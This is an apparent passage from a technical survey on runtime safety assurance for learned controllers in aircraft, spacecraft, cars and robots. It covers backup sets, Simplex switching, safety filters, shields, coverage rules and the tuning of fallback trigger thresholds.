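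The room an aircraft needs depends on its heading. With a margin of 100 metres, an aircraft already banked at 30 degrees needs 736 metres if it is flying straight at the boundary, because the centre of its turning circle is as far from the boundary as the aircraft is. If it is flying parallel to the boundary, it needs 100 metres when it turns away and 1,372 metres when it turns towards the boundary. An aircraft with its wings level needs more room because it travels further while it rolls into the turn. A simulation of the backup manoeuvre includes this extra distance.

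In a steady wind of 10 metres per second, an aircraft circling at a constant bank drifts about 670 metres downwind on every lap, which is more than the radius of the circle. It could start with the required clearance and cross the boundary on its second lap. The fallback therefore has to adjust the bank during each lap, or the designer has to reserve a much larger area.

Singletary and colleagues tested the backup-set method in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The aircraft had to stay on one side of a single straight boundary. The backup manoeuvre was a level half-turn away from the boundary, and the backup set contained the states in which the aircraft had completed that turn. From there it could safely keep flying away from the boundary indefinitely, so it did not need to circle. The aircraft did not cross the boundary even when the pilot deliberately tried to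 make it do so. It slightly exceeded a separate limit on g-forces, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The tests are good evidence that the method can work on a real aircraft, but they used a human pilot in place of a learned component and covered only 14 scenarios.

Fuel also limits how long an aircraft can circle. An aircraft that burns 60 kilograms an hour and has 40 kilograms beyond what it needs to reach an airport and land can circle for 40 minutes, or about 36 laps. If the designer adds fuel as a state variable, the circle is no longer a forward invariant set, because the fuel level only falls. The only flying states in the viability kernel of this fuller model are those from which the aircraft can still land safely. Circling gives the crew or the computer time to deal with the fault, but it steadily reduces the options for landing.

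### Safe orbits

A spacecraft can sometimes stay in a repeating motion without using any fuel. Consider an inspection craft near a target satellite in a circular orbit. Let x be its distance above the target and y its distance ahead of it. With its thrusters off, the inspection craft follows a closed ellipse around the target if its speeds in these two directions satisfy:

ẋ = (n/2)y and ẏ = −2nx

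Here n is 2π divided by the time the target takes to orbit the Earth. The ellipse is twice as long as it is wide in the plane of the orbit, and its closest approach to the target is half its width. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses such ellipses as a backup set. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes them as safe parking orbits.

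These orbits are less secure than a parked car because a small error in speed makes them drift. Suppose the target circles the Earth every 90 minutes and the ellipse comes no closer to it than 100 metres. A speed error of one centimetre per second along the orbit then shifts the ellipse by about 160 metres on every lap. *Constrained Spacecraft Relative Motion Planning Exploiting Periodic Natural Motion Trajectories and Invariance* (2017) therefore treats the ellipses as safe only for short periods, after which the craft needs its thrusters again.

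*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a check that simulates the craft drifting with its thrusters off and rejects any state that leads to a collision. Only an infinitely long simulation would guarantee safety for all time, and the paper's simulation covers 500 seconds, less than a tenth of a 90-minute orbit. That might be long enough to restart a computer, but it is too short to ensure safety after a permanent loss of thrust.

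A designer who can count on some thrusters working can allow more states. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) allows any state from which the craft can still escape to a safe higher or lower orbit, even with some of its thrusters stuck off. This restricts normal operation less than requiring the craft to be safe with no thrust at all, but the fallback then depends on the remaining thrusters.

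### What the model leaves out

The wall in the example was fixed, but on a road the safety of a stopped car also depends on what everyone else does. A car stopped on a railway crossing is in a stable state, but it is not safe if a train comes. If a car stops just beyond a bend and the next driver, travelling at 30 metres per second, first sees it from 60 metres away, that driver cannot stop in time, because by the same inequality they need 75 metres.

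Designers can add moving road users to the model, but the backup set then changes with time. In *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a robot must allow for obstacles that may be hidden from its sensors. At each moment, the backup manoeuvre must avoid every place a hidden obstacle could have reached by then, and it must end in a set that stays clear of such places afterwards. The guarantee for this final set holds only until the robot updates its predictions, because new information can change the set abruptly.

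The model can also be too pessimistic. If it allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, even a car stopped at the roadside is never safe, because somebody could swerve into it. The viability kernel might then be empty. To get a usable answer, the designer has to assume that other people behave within certain bounds, and the guarantee holds only while they do.

A mathematical backup set is not yet a safe state, which is a condition in which the system can remain at acceptable risk. The equations can show that the system is able to stay there, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable, and they account only for dangers included in the model. For example, an aircraft may be circling exactly as planned while a storm approaches or a passenger needs a hospital.

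Road-vehicle engineers partly acknowledge this in the term "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this condition is only the least risky one available and not necessarily safe. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that stopping also relies on the surroundings being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle.

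According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle must take its surroundings into account to minimise risk, and a manoeuvre that ignores them should not be called "minimal risk". But a car that has lost its cameras may be unable to tell whether the hard shoulder is empty.

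## Choosing and building the fallback

A safe state is useful only if the system can still reach it after something has failed. The main fallback designs differ in how much they interfere with the learned component and in what information they require about the system's state.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture lets a command through only if the backup controller could still recover afterwards. ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of the aviation standard F3269, divides the work among four kinds of component. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions keep it in a safe state. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the learned component's job would normally require the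 highest level of development assurance, these four need that level. Engineers must be able to trust the backup more than the learned component, even if the backup flies less well.

This arrangement lets developers retrain the learned component without redoing the safety argument for everything around it. Its weakness is that switching at the right time depends on the engineers' estimate of which states the backup can recover from. If they overestimate that set, the switch comes too late, and if they underestimate it, the backup keeps interrupting the learned component unnecessarily.

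*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding the set of recoverable states. Engineers can approximate the set beforehand with a fixed ellipsoid, which takes almost no computing at run time but leaves out many of the states. Black-box Simplex instead checks each proposed sequence of commands during operation and follows a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time. It interrupts the learned controller less often, but a small onboard computer may miss its deadlines. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that another variant, neural Simplex, reduces unnecessary switches by letting the backup controller pass some information to the learned one.

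### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch discards the whole command even when a small correction would do. A safety filter looks for the nearest acceptable command instead:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over the available commands u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u_L is the learned component's command, h is the safety margin in state x, and ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under command u. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The inequality, called the control barrier condition, lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function, and a filter that enforces the condition keeps the system in the safe set.

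Take a delivery robot heading for a wall, with motors that can set its speed almost at once. The command u is its speed towards the wall, and the margin is the distance d, so ḣ = −u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes:

u ≤ 0.5d

Suppose the learned component commands a speed of 4 metres per second towards the wall. At 10 metres from the wall the limit is 5, so the filter passes the command unchanged. At 6 metres the filter reduces it to 3, and at 1 metre to 0.5. The filter starts to act at 8 metres, and from then on the distance shrinks as 8e^(−0.5t). After six seconds the robot is 40 centimetres from the wall and barely moving. If the learned component commands the robot to reverse, the filter doesn't change the command.

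The same filter would fail on a car, which cannot change its speed instantly. At 30 metres per second, the filter would leave the command unchanged until the wall was 60 metres away, and then require a deceleration of 15 metres per second squared. The car from the earlier example can manage only 6, and it needs 75 metres to stop. A smaller factor of 0.2 keeps the required deceleration within the brakes' limit, but the filter then starts slowing the car at 150 metres, twice its stopping distance.

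Engineers can avoid both problems by building the condition from a simulated backup manoeuvre that ends in a backup set. Some acceptable command then always exists, because the backup command is one. This costs computing time. According to van Wijk and colleagues, a system with n state variables needs n + n² differential equations solved at every step, which comes to 182 for a quadrotor model with 13 variables. They propose a cheaper filter that mixes the two commands:

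u = (1 − μ)u_L + μu_B

Here u_B is the backup command, and the filter uses the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that satisfies the safety conditions. A formula gives μ directly, so the computer does not need to run an optimisation. Earlier mixing methods set μ with a hand-tuned function of the margin. In a simulation where the main controller kept pushing the system towards a forbidden line, the hand-tuned mix made the system oscillate at the line, but the new one did not.

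A filter interferes least of all the designs here, but it depends on knowing the state. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, point out that existing filters assume either perfect knowledge of the state or an estimate of known accuracy. That assumption fails when a network misinterprets camera images, so filters suit learned controllers with trustworthy sensors much better than they suit learned perception.

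### Blocking actions that break a rule

Some properties concern the order of events. An aircraft must not enter a runway crossing until the tower has cleared it:

□(crossing → cleared)

A shield enforces such a rule by blocking every action that could lead to a violation later. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program can build a shield from the rule and a model of the surroundings. The program treats the problem as a game in which the system chooses actions and the surroundings respond in the worst way the model allows.

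Suppose engineers divide the taxiway into cells. Each second the aircraft moves zero, one or two cells, and that number can change by at most one from one second to the next. The tower may withhold clearance indefinitely. An aircraft that has just moved two cells and has none left before the crossing has not yet broken a rule, but it will, because it must move at least one more cell. The program marks this state as lost. It then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more. With two cells left before the crossing, the finished shield blocks a two-cell move and allows a slower one. Once the tower gives clearance, the shield allows both.

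A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the learned component chooses, and a post-shield replaces a forbidden choice afterwards. Either can protect the system during training as well as in service. Könighofer and colleagues report that one group wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and used shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead to produce the safest game-playing agents available at the time.

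Shields are harder to build for physical systems. Computing one in advance requires analysing every reachable state, and the resulting table can be too large to store. Designers can instead have the system analyse only the next few steps during operation, but the method the survey describes has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits only machines that can safely wait for an answer, which excludes a car in traffic. For continuous motion, no general algorithm can find the shield that blocks only what it must, so designers accept one that blocks more than necessary.

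Shields and backup controllers work well together. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest using a shield to restrict individual actions when a violation is local, and transferring control to a backup controller when an important assumption has failed or the system is close to a safety boundary.

### Slowing down or doing less

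Halving a vehicle's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, so a speed limit is often the cheapest fallback. Bansal and colleagues show how to calculate one. Their car has a simple, non-learned obstacle detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the detection program. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The detector will find an obstacle 0.6 metres tall from 50 metres away, so a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared can safely travel at up to 24.5 metres per second, ignoring reaction time. For an obstacle 0.3 metres tall, the guaranteed range is only 20 metres, and the safe speed drops to 15.5 metres per second. The designer has to decide the smallest obstacle that the car must detect.

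The speed limit works here because a trustworthy detector can protect the car at speeds below the limit. Driving slowly would not provide that protection if the car were controlled only by a network producing wrong outputs.

A system can also give up part of its task. ASTM's definition allows a recovery function to be "fail functional" as well as "fail safe", so that capability declines in steps. Zheng and colleagues give restricted speed and a safe hover as examples of what a verified backup might provide.

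### Handing over to a person

ASTM also allows a person to serve as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design for a light aircraft with a learning autopilot, in which an automatic recovery function acts first and the pilot is the backup. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take hold of the controls. Similarly, test programmes for experimental aircraft have long used a safety pilot to handle what the automatic protections miss.

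A person can adapt to failures that no designer foresaw, but needs time. The 2017 edition of F3269 counted human response time as part of recovery time. The taxiing aircraft can drift to its 1.5-metre limit in about three and a half seconds, so if the supervisor needs five seconds to look up, understand the problem and reach the controls, handover cannot prevent that violation. An automatic fallback has to keep the aircraft safe first, and the person can then decide what to do.

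Zheng and colleagues want the system to show operators why it intervened, which assumption failed, what has become more uncertain, and whether control has already passed to the backup. Without that last item, two controllers may act at once, or neither may act. Zheng and colleagues also call for research on predicting the need for a handover before it becomes urgent.

Even a well-informed person cannot serve as the fallback if they depend on the part that failed. A remote operator who sees the road only through the car's cameras cannot help when the cameras fail. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that a handover to a human is always safe. Designers should test whether it is safe in each situation, as they would test any other backup.

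### The coverage rule

F3269 gives designers a way to do this systematically. They begin with the full range of conditions in which they want to use the learned component, described by quantities such as speed, sensor range or field of view. At each operating point, Nagarajan and colleagues explain, two things must be available: a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function, and a recovery function that can keep the system safe there. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or disallow operation at that point. With M for the conditions each monitor covers and R for those each recovery function covers, the rule is:

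permitted = intended ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what they share.

Suppose a designer wants an aircraft to taxi using a learned component at up to 30 knots on wet and dry surfaces. A satellite-based monitor can detect drift in time at up to 25 knots, but buildings block its signal beside the terminal. Emergency braking keeps the aircraft on the pavement at up to 30 knots in the dry and 15 in the wet. On open taxiways, the aircraft may therefore use the component at up to 25 knots in the dry and 15 in the wet. Beside the terminal it may not use the component, even though the brakes work there and the component might too. If the designer adds a camera-based monitor that works beside the terminal in daylight at up to 10 knots, the aircraft may use the component there under those conditions.

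Overlap between the two sets is not sufficient, because the monitor and the recovery function also have to work together. If the alarm means "position unknown" and the only recovery function steers back to the centreline, the operating point looks covered, but the recovery cannot work without knowing the position. Designers need to check each pair of monitor and recovery function under the failure it is supposed to handle.

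Extra recovery functions widen coverage but can conflict. One may command a climb to avoid the ground while another commands a descent to avoid traffic. Under F3269, the safety monitor must select a single source of commands, so the designer has to set priorities in advance. Nagarajan and colleagues do not specify how to do this and call for more research.

### Several backup controllers

Jäger and colleagues (October 2026) developed a method for choosing among backup controllers and tested it on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of a path. They picked two of 24 versions of a standard path-following controller. One recovers from a wider range of states, and the other drives faster.

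Before the robot moves, a program works out the states from which each backup controller can return it to the path without breaking the limit. It does this separately for different path curvatures, which takes about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. During operation, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the states that are safe for every curvature it may meet. The robot carries out the learned component's command if at least one backup could recover from the predicted result. Once the faster backup can complete a recovery, the wide-range one can pass control to it.

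In 1,000 simulated runs for each set-up, the robot never broke the limit. With both backups available, the main controller stayed in control until the robot was 0.44 metres off the path on average, compared with 0.41 metres with the wide-range backup alone and 0.39 metres with the faster backup alone. Recovery took an average of 2.5 seconds with both backups and 2.8 seconds with the wide-range backup alone.

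The real robot slipped and responded in ways that the model left out. The researchers injected faults while it drove round circles of three sizes, and varied how far ahead it predicted its state before deciding whether to switch. Each step is a twentieth of a second. The table gives the largest distance from the path, in metres, over all three circles:

| Steps predicted ahead | Wide-range backup only | Faster backup only | Both backups |
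|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Predicting one step ahead had been enough in the simulation that used the same model as the proof, but on the real robot it allowed deviations of around ten metres. At ten steps, each backup controller stayed within the limit on its own, but the pair together exceeded it when the robot had switched straight to the faster controller. At fifteen steps, every version stayed within the limit. The researchers then used the pair to protect a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track, predicting twelve steps ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path.

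The method is fast enough for a small robot. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, within a limit of 50. But the gain from a second backup was small, and the extra transition introduced a failure, so these results give only weak support for adding one to a system where the first already covers the intended conditions. A second backup is more useful where it fills a gap in coverage.

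### When the learned part is perception

In all these designs, the backup needs enough information about its surroundings to act. If the learned component interprets the camera images, its failure removes that information, and the system may have no other source for it.

Sinha and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by ensuring that the system always has a fallback that doesn't depend on its learned perception. They used model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. Their version makes two plans at every step. One pursues the goal using the learned perception. The other is a fallback plan that uses only the sensors expected to keep working, such as a speed sensor, and ends in a recovery set, where the system can stay safe without the lost information. Both plans must begin with the same command, so carrying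 it out keeps the fallback available. If the monitor detects a perception failure, the system follows the rest of the fallback plan it made while perception still worked.

A simulated delivery drone crossing a busy road illustrates the method. The drone can land without its vision but must not land on the road, so the recovery set is the ground on either side. As the drone approaches, it keeps a plan for landing on the near side. It slows down, and it crosses only when it has a plan for reaching the far side even if its vision fails on the way. A comparison drone looked for an escape only after its vision had failed, and crash-landed on the road. The monitor in these simulations was perfect.

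A second test used a real detection method on a simulated taxiing aircraft. The researchers trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and exposed it to worsening weather, including rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires no knowledge of the aircraft's position. An autoencoder flagged unfamiliar images, and the researchers used 100 calibration runs to set its alarm level. At a risk tolerance of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway in 900 test runs. In more than 80 per cent of the runs where the aircraft stopped, it would otherwise have failed.

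For this test to guarantee a limit of δ on the share of perception failures it misses, engineers need more than 1/δ − 1 calibration runs in which perception failed. With fewer, the monitor sounds the alarm all the time. A limit of 10 per cent therefore requires at least ten such runs, and a limit of one in a thousand requires at least a thousand. The guarantee also requires calibration conditions that match those in service. The method is practical for preparing a trained system for a new airport, but it cannot by itself support the very small failure rates that aviation expects. It also assumes that the surviving sensors stay accurate, and it has no way to resume normal operation after a fault.

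### Letting the backup use learned outputs

A car needs to detect obstacles even while it is stopping. Perception Simplex, which Bansal and several of the same colleagues published in 2024, uses the simpler lidar detector described above for this. The detector only determines whether something is there, so it cannot tell a pedestrian from a mattress, but the car should not hit either. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the car brakes to a full stop. But the detector cannot locate lanes, so the car also stops for objects that are not in its way.

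Synergistic Simplex (May 2026) adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned components. When the safety layer rejects a planned movement, it sends the obstacle's location to the learned planner and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that fails too. The safety layer also uses the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries to choose its response to an obstacle. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away.

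Safety layers normally avoid using learned outputs, because an error in one could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues allow a learned output only if it neither feeds into the function that the layer protects nor depends on that function. Lane detection qualifies because neither it nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. An image-processing step that feeds the learned obstacle detector would not qualify, because a single error there could mislead both the detector and its backup.

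They tested the lane information in the CARLA driving simulator with parked obstacles that the learned driver had been made to miss. Each system drove each scenario ten times:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

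No system hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected car finished the route, because both stopped and that ended the test. The learned driver in CARLA could not accept requests for a new plan, so the researchers tested those requests in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, but the tests used empty roads, clear weather and stationary obstacles. The proof also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes that the sensors work. Nobody has yet tested both links in one car.

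The independence condition is weaker than its name suggests. Lane detection and obstacle detection may not feed into each other, but they use the same sensors, and fog could mislead both. The paper's own formulas show what happens then. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error makes the car's behaviour unsafe, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle error, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the chances of unsafe behaviour are:

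- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃
- learned driver alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Bansal and colleagues answer that neither design promises safety when lane detection fails, and that a car that cannot detect its lane is in danger anyway. That is true, but the older design would still have braked for the obstacle. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which the experiments did not measure.

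### Whether a simpler backup is always possible

Cofer asks whether anyone can define a backup that is easier to verify than the network. When the task is complex, this question becomes an objection to the whole approach. Engineers use neural networks to interpret street scenes because hand-written rules did not do it well enough. A backup that could keep driving down the same street would need much the same abilities and would be just as hard to verify.

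Zheng and colleagues reply that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety, which may be much easier than completing the task. The drone example shows why this is plausible, since the drone needs obstacle detection to navigate a city but not to sit in a field. Bansal and colleagues similarly have their detector determine only whether an obstacle exists.

The backup does not have to work everywhere. Sinha and colleagues change the drone's normal behaviour so that it stays within reach of a landing place. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method in which engineers have verified the backup strategy for only part of the state space. When the learned component strays outside that part, the method guides it back. This reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour outside the verified part but does not rule it out. The coverage rule is stricter and forbids operation there.

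These replies succeed when reaching safety requires less knowledge than continuing. That is true of an aircraft taxiing on an empty runway and of a drone with open ground below. It is doubtful for a car among moving traffic and pedestrians, where even a safe stop depends on predicting what other people will do. A second neural network with different sensors might help there, but engineers would then have two components they cannot fully verify, and would need evidence that they rarely fail together.

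The objection is therefore strong against a backup that has to continue the task, but much weaker against one that only has to end it safely. Where ending the task safely is just as hard as continuing it, the coverage rule still clearly prohibits operation. This may keep a taxiing system off a few stretches of pavement, but it could keep a robotaxi off most of the streets its customers want to use.

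## When to take control from the learned component and when to return it

A fallback that starts too late cannot prevent the violation, however good it is. The designer therefore has to choose a trigger threshold, the point at which the monitor takes control from the learned component. For a car approaching an obstacle, the threshold is a distance. It has to exceed the stopping distance v²/2a from the wall example, because the car keeps moving at full speed while the system detects the danger and the brakes build up pressure. If that delay lasts τ seconds, the monitor must act when the distance to the obstacle falls to:

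d = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

At 30 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and no margin, the car covers 15 metres before the brakes take effect. If it can then slow at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 75 metres, so the trigger distance is 90 metres. On a wet road where it can slow at only 3 metres per second squared, the trigger distance is 165 metres. A threshold set for the dry road triggers braking 75 metres too late on the wet one, and the car hits the obstacle at about 76 km/h.

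For other systems, engineers have the backup take over when h(x) ≤ ε, where h is the margin to the edge of the safe set and ε is a small positive buffer, so that some margin remains at the switch. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the threshold must allow for timing and latency, the recovery function's ability to restore safety, and a sufficient safety margin.

The margin also has to cover errors in the model, and simulation is a poor guide to their size. Before their trials on a real robot, Jäger and colleagues ran a simulation that included wheel slip and sensor noise. When the monitor predicted ten steps ahead, the robot's largest deviation from the circular path was between 0.67 and 0.81 metres, depending on the backup controller, against a limit of one metre. At fifteen steps it fell to between 0.40 and 0.47 metres, but the backup took over sooner than it needed to, so they judged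 ten steps best. The simulation was accurate enough to rule out predicting one step ahead, but not to choose between ten and fifteen, since ten proved too few for the pair of backups on the real robot.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A cautious designer could use the 165-metre threshold on every road. On a dry road, the car would then brake 2.5 seconds earlier than necessary, often for obstacles that the learned driver was about to avoid. A fallback triggered when no violation was coming is a false alarm. The opposite error is a missed detection, when a violation is coming and the monitor does not react. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Better information, such as a reliable measurement of road friction in this case, can reduce both.

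The same trade-off affects the monitor's inputs. Jäger and colleagues' robot estimated the curvature of its path by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. Using 30 waypoints on each side smoothed out noise but could underestimate a sharp bend, which might cause a missed detection. With only five, the estimate followed bends accurately, but noise triggered unnecessary interventions.

The acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections depend on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with aircraft. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds, and they can take the stairs, so designers accept false alarms to avoid closing the door on somebody. An aircraft that pulls up for no reason interrupts its mission, and one pilot thought a single such event would lead pilots to switch the protection off. An overcautious threshold can therefore cause more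 missed detections, because the protection misses every violation while it is off.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when the monitor runs constantly. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the system intervenes without cause about every 2.8 hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, the operator gets about 360 false alarms for each real emergency.

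Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before taking control. If each image has a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. At ten images a second, waiting for the two extra images adds 0.2 seconds to τ, or 6 metres of travel at 30 metres per second. But a shadow that misleads the network in one image will usually still be there in the next, so the errors are not independent and the real benefit is much smaller.

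Uber used a longer delay in the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the company was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Its software therefore suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. The software declared an emergency only if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, which were also the limits on its own braking. Unless the hazard moved away or proved false, the car would be even less able to avoid the collision after the delay. If the hazard remained, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually.

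In Tempe, the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When it began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed nearly 27 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, so braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit at about 63 km/h. Full braking at that rate from the start of the suppression would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, and braking that built up no faster than the software allowed would have cut it to perhaps 50 or 55 km/h.

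The more serious failure came earlier, in prediction. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and discarding the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. A better threshold could not have corrected that failure. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

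Zoox's automated vehicles made the opposite error. After investigating sudden hard braking, the US road-safety regulator linked the vehicles to four collisions (NHTSA, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously" and wrongly anticipated collisions. It recalled 258 vehicles and corrected the fault with a software update. The recall notice (NHTSA, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle braking hard when a motorcyclist rapidly approaches from behind, which makes a collision more likely.

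### Setting the threshold from recorded runs

Engineers can set the threshold from data when no stopping-distance formula exists. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) offers two methods for monitors that use a neural network to interpret sensor data. The first maximizes the F1 score, a measure that balances missed detections against false alarms. The second guarantees that the monitor will detect a minimum share of true events, because a miss often does more harm than a false alarm.

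A designer can also limit false alarms directly. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs, each with a peak danger score. The designer sorts these peaks from lowest to highest and sets the alarm threshold just above the 95th. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) provides a similar guarantee for a threshold that changes during the run. Like the forecast guarantees, both hold only while new runs resemble the recorded ones.

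A limit on the false-trigger rate per step is much weaker than the same limit per run. *AEGIS* (2026), a method for triggering a robot's backup, aims for a false-trigger rate of 10 per cent at each step. If the steps were independent, a run of 20 steps would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one false trigger. Steps in a real run are correlated, so the actual chance depends on the robot, and the paper reports measured trigger rates instead of relying on the target.

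Sometimes no threshold is good enough. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) concerns robots whose controllers turn images and written instructions into movements. Its method tests each threshold against one limit on missed failures and another on false alarms, and selects none if every threshold fails either limit. Passing such a test takes many recorded failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a threshold misses at most 10 per cent of failures, the monitor has to catch all of 29 recorded failures, or 45 out of 46. If no threshold passes for a set of conditions, those conditions fail the coverage rule.

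### Measuring nuisance

Hobbs and colleagues suggest four measures of how much a safety system interferes:

- Activations: how often the fallback takes control, or for how long in total.
- Size of correction: how far the final command differs from the one the learned component gave.
- Closeness to the limit: whether the fallback acts near the safety limit and stays inactive far from it.
- Size of the safe set: how much room the learned component has to operate freely.

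The measures can disagree. A filter that reduces a car's speed by 1 per cent for ten minutes is active far longer than a three-second emergency stop, but its corrections are much smaller. Closeness to the limit seems the most useful of the four measures, because it helps separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones. Comparisons between safety systems are fair only if each system protects the same learned component with the same faults. They also need to include a safety result, because a system that never intervenes has no activations or corrections even when it should have intervened.

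### Latched and unlatched designs

Once the backup has control, the system needs a rule for returning it. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the trigger condition is no longer true. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Hobbs and colleagues give several examples: the backup has followed its manoeuvre for a fixed time, the system has reached a particular configuration, or a person has assessed the problem and returned control. Some latched systems require a supervised computer reset.

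An unlatched design can alternate rapidly between controllers. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's monitor runs ten times a second and gives control to a backup only while the aircraft is more than 1 metre from the centreline. A shadow makes the network steer outwards at 0.44 metres per second, and the backup steers back at the same speed. If we ignore the time the aircraft takes to turn, it might be 1.02 metres out at one check, so the backup takes over. At the next check it is 0.98 metres out, and the network gets control back. At the check after that it is 1.02 metres out again, and control keeps switching ten times a second for as long as the shadow lasts.

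Chatter is rapid switching back and forth between the learned controller and its backup. It wears out actuators, interrupts other equipment and jolts passengers. It can also make the system unstable when each controller would be stable on its own, because switching at the wrong moments can amplify an oscillation that either controller would have damped.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend safety filters to avoid chatter, because a filter's corrections vary smoothly. Jäger and colleagues report that filters can chatter too, when small fluctuations near the boundary switch a constraint on and off. Both are probably right, because a filter's corrections are smooth if the state estimate is smooth, but measurement noise can make them jump.

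### Hysteresis and minimum dwell time

Hysteresis means using different thresholds for taking and returning control. If the backup takes over at 1 metre and returns control at 0.3 metres, the aircraft has to move 0.7 metres between switches, which takes 1.6 seconds at 0.44 metres per second. In general, if the thresholds differ by b and the measured quantity changes by at most L per second, at least b/L seconds pass between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a version of this result for a gap that varies with the state.

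A minimum dwell time instead keeps the backup in control for a set period. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use this rule:

u = u_L if x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t_B + T; otherwise u = u_B

As before, u_L and u_B are the learned and backup commands, x′ is the state predicted after the learned command, and S is the region from which the backup can recover safely. The backup took over at time t_B, and T is the dwell time. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) states that a short dwell time allows frequent switching and possible instability, while a long one makes the system slow to respond.

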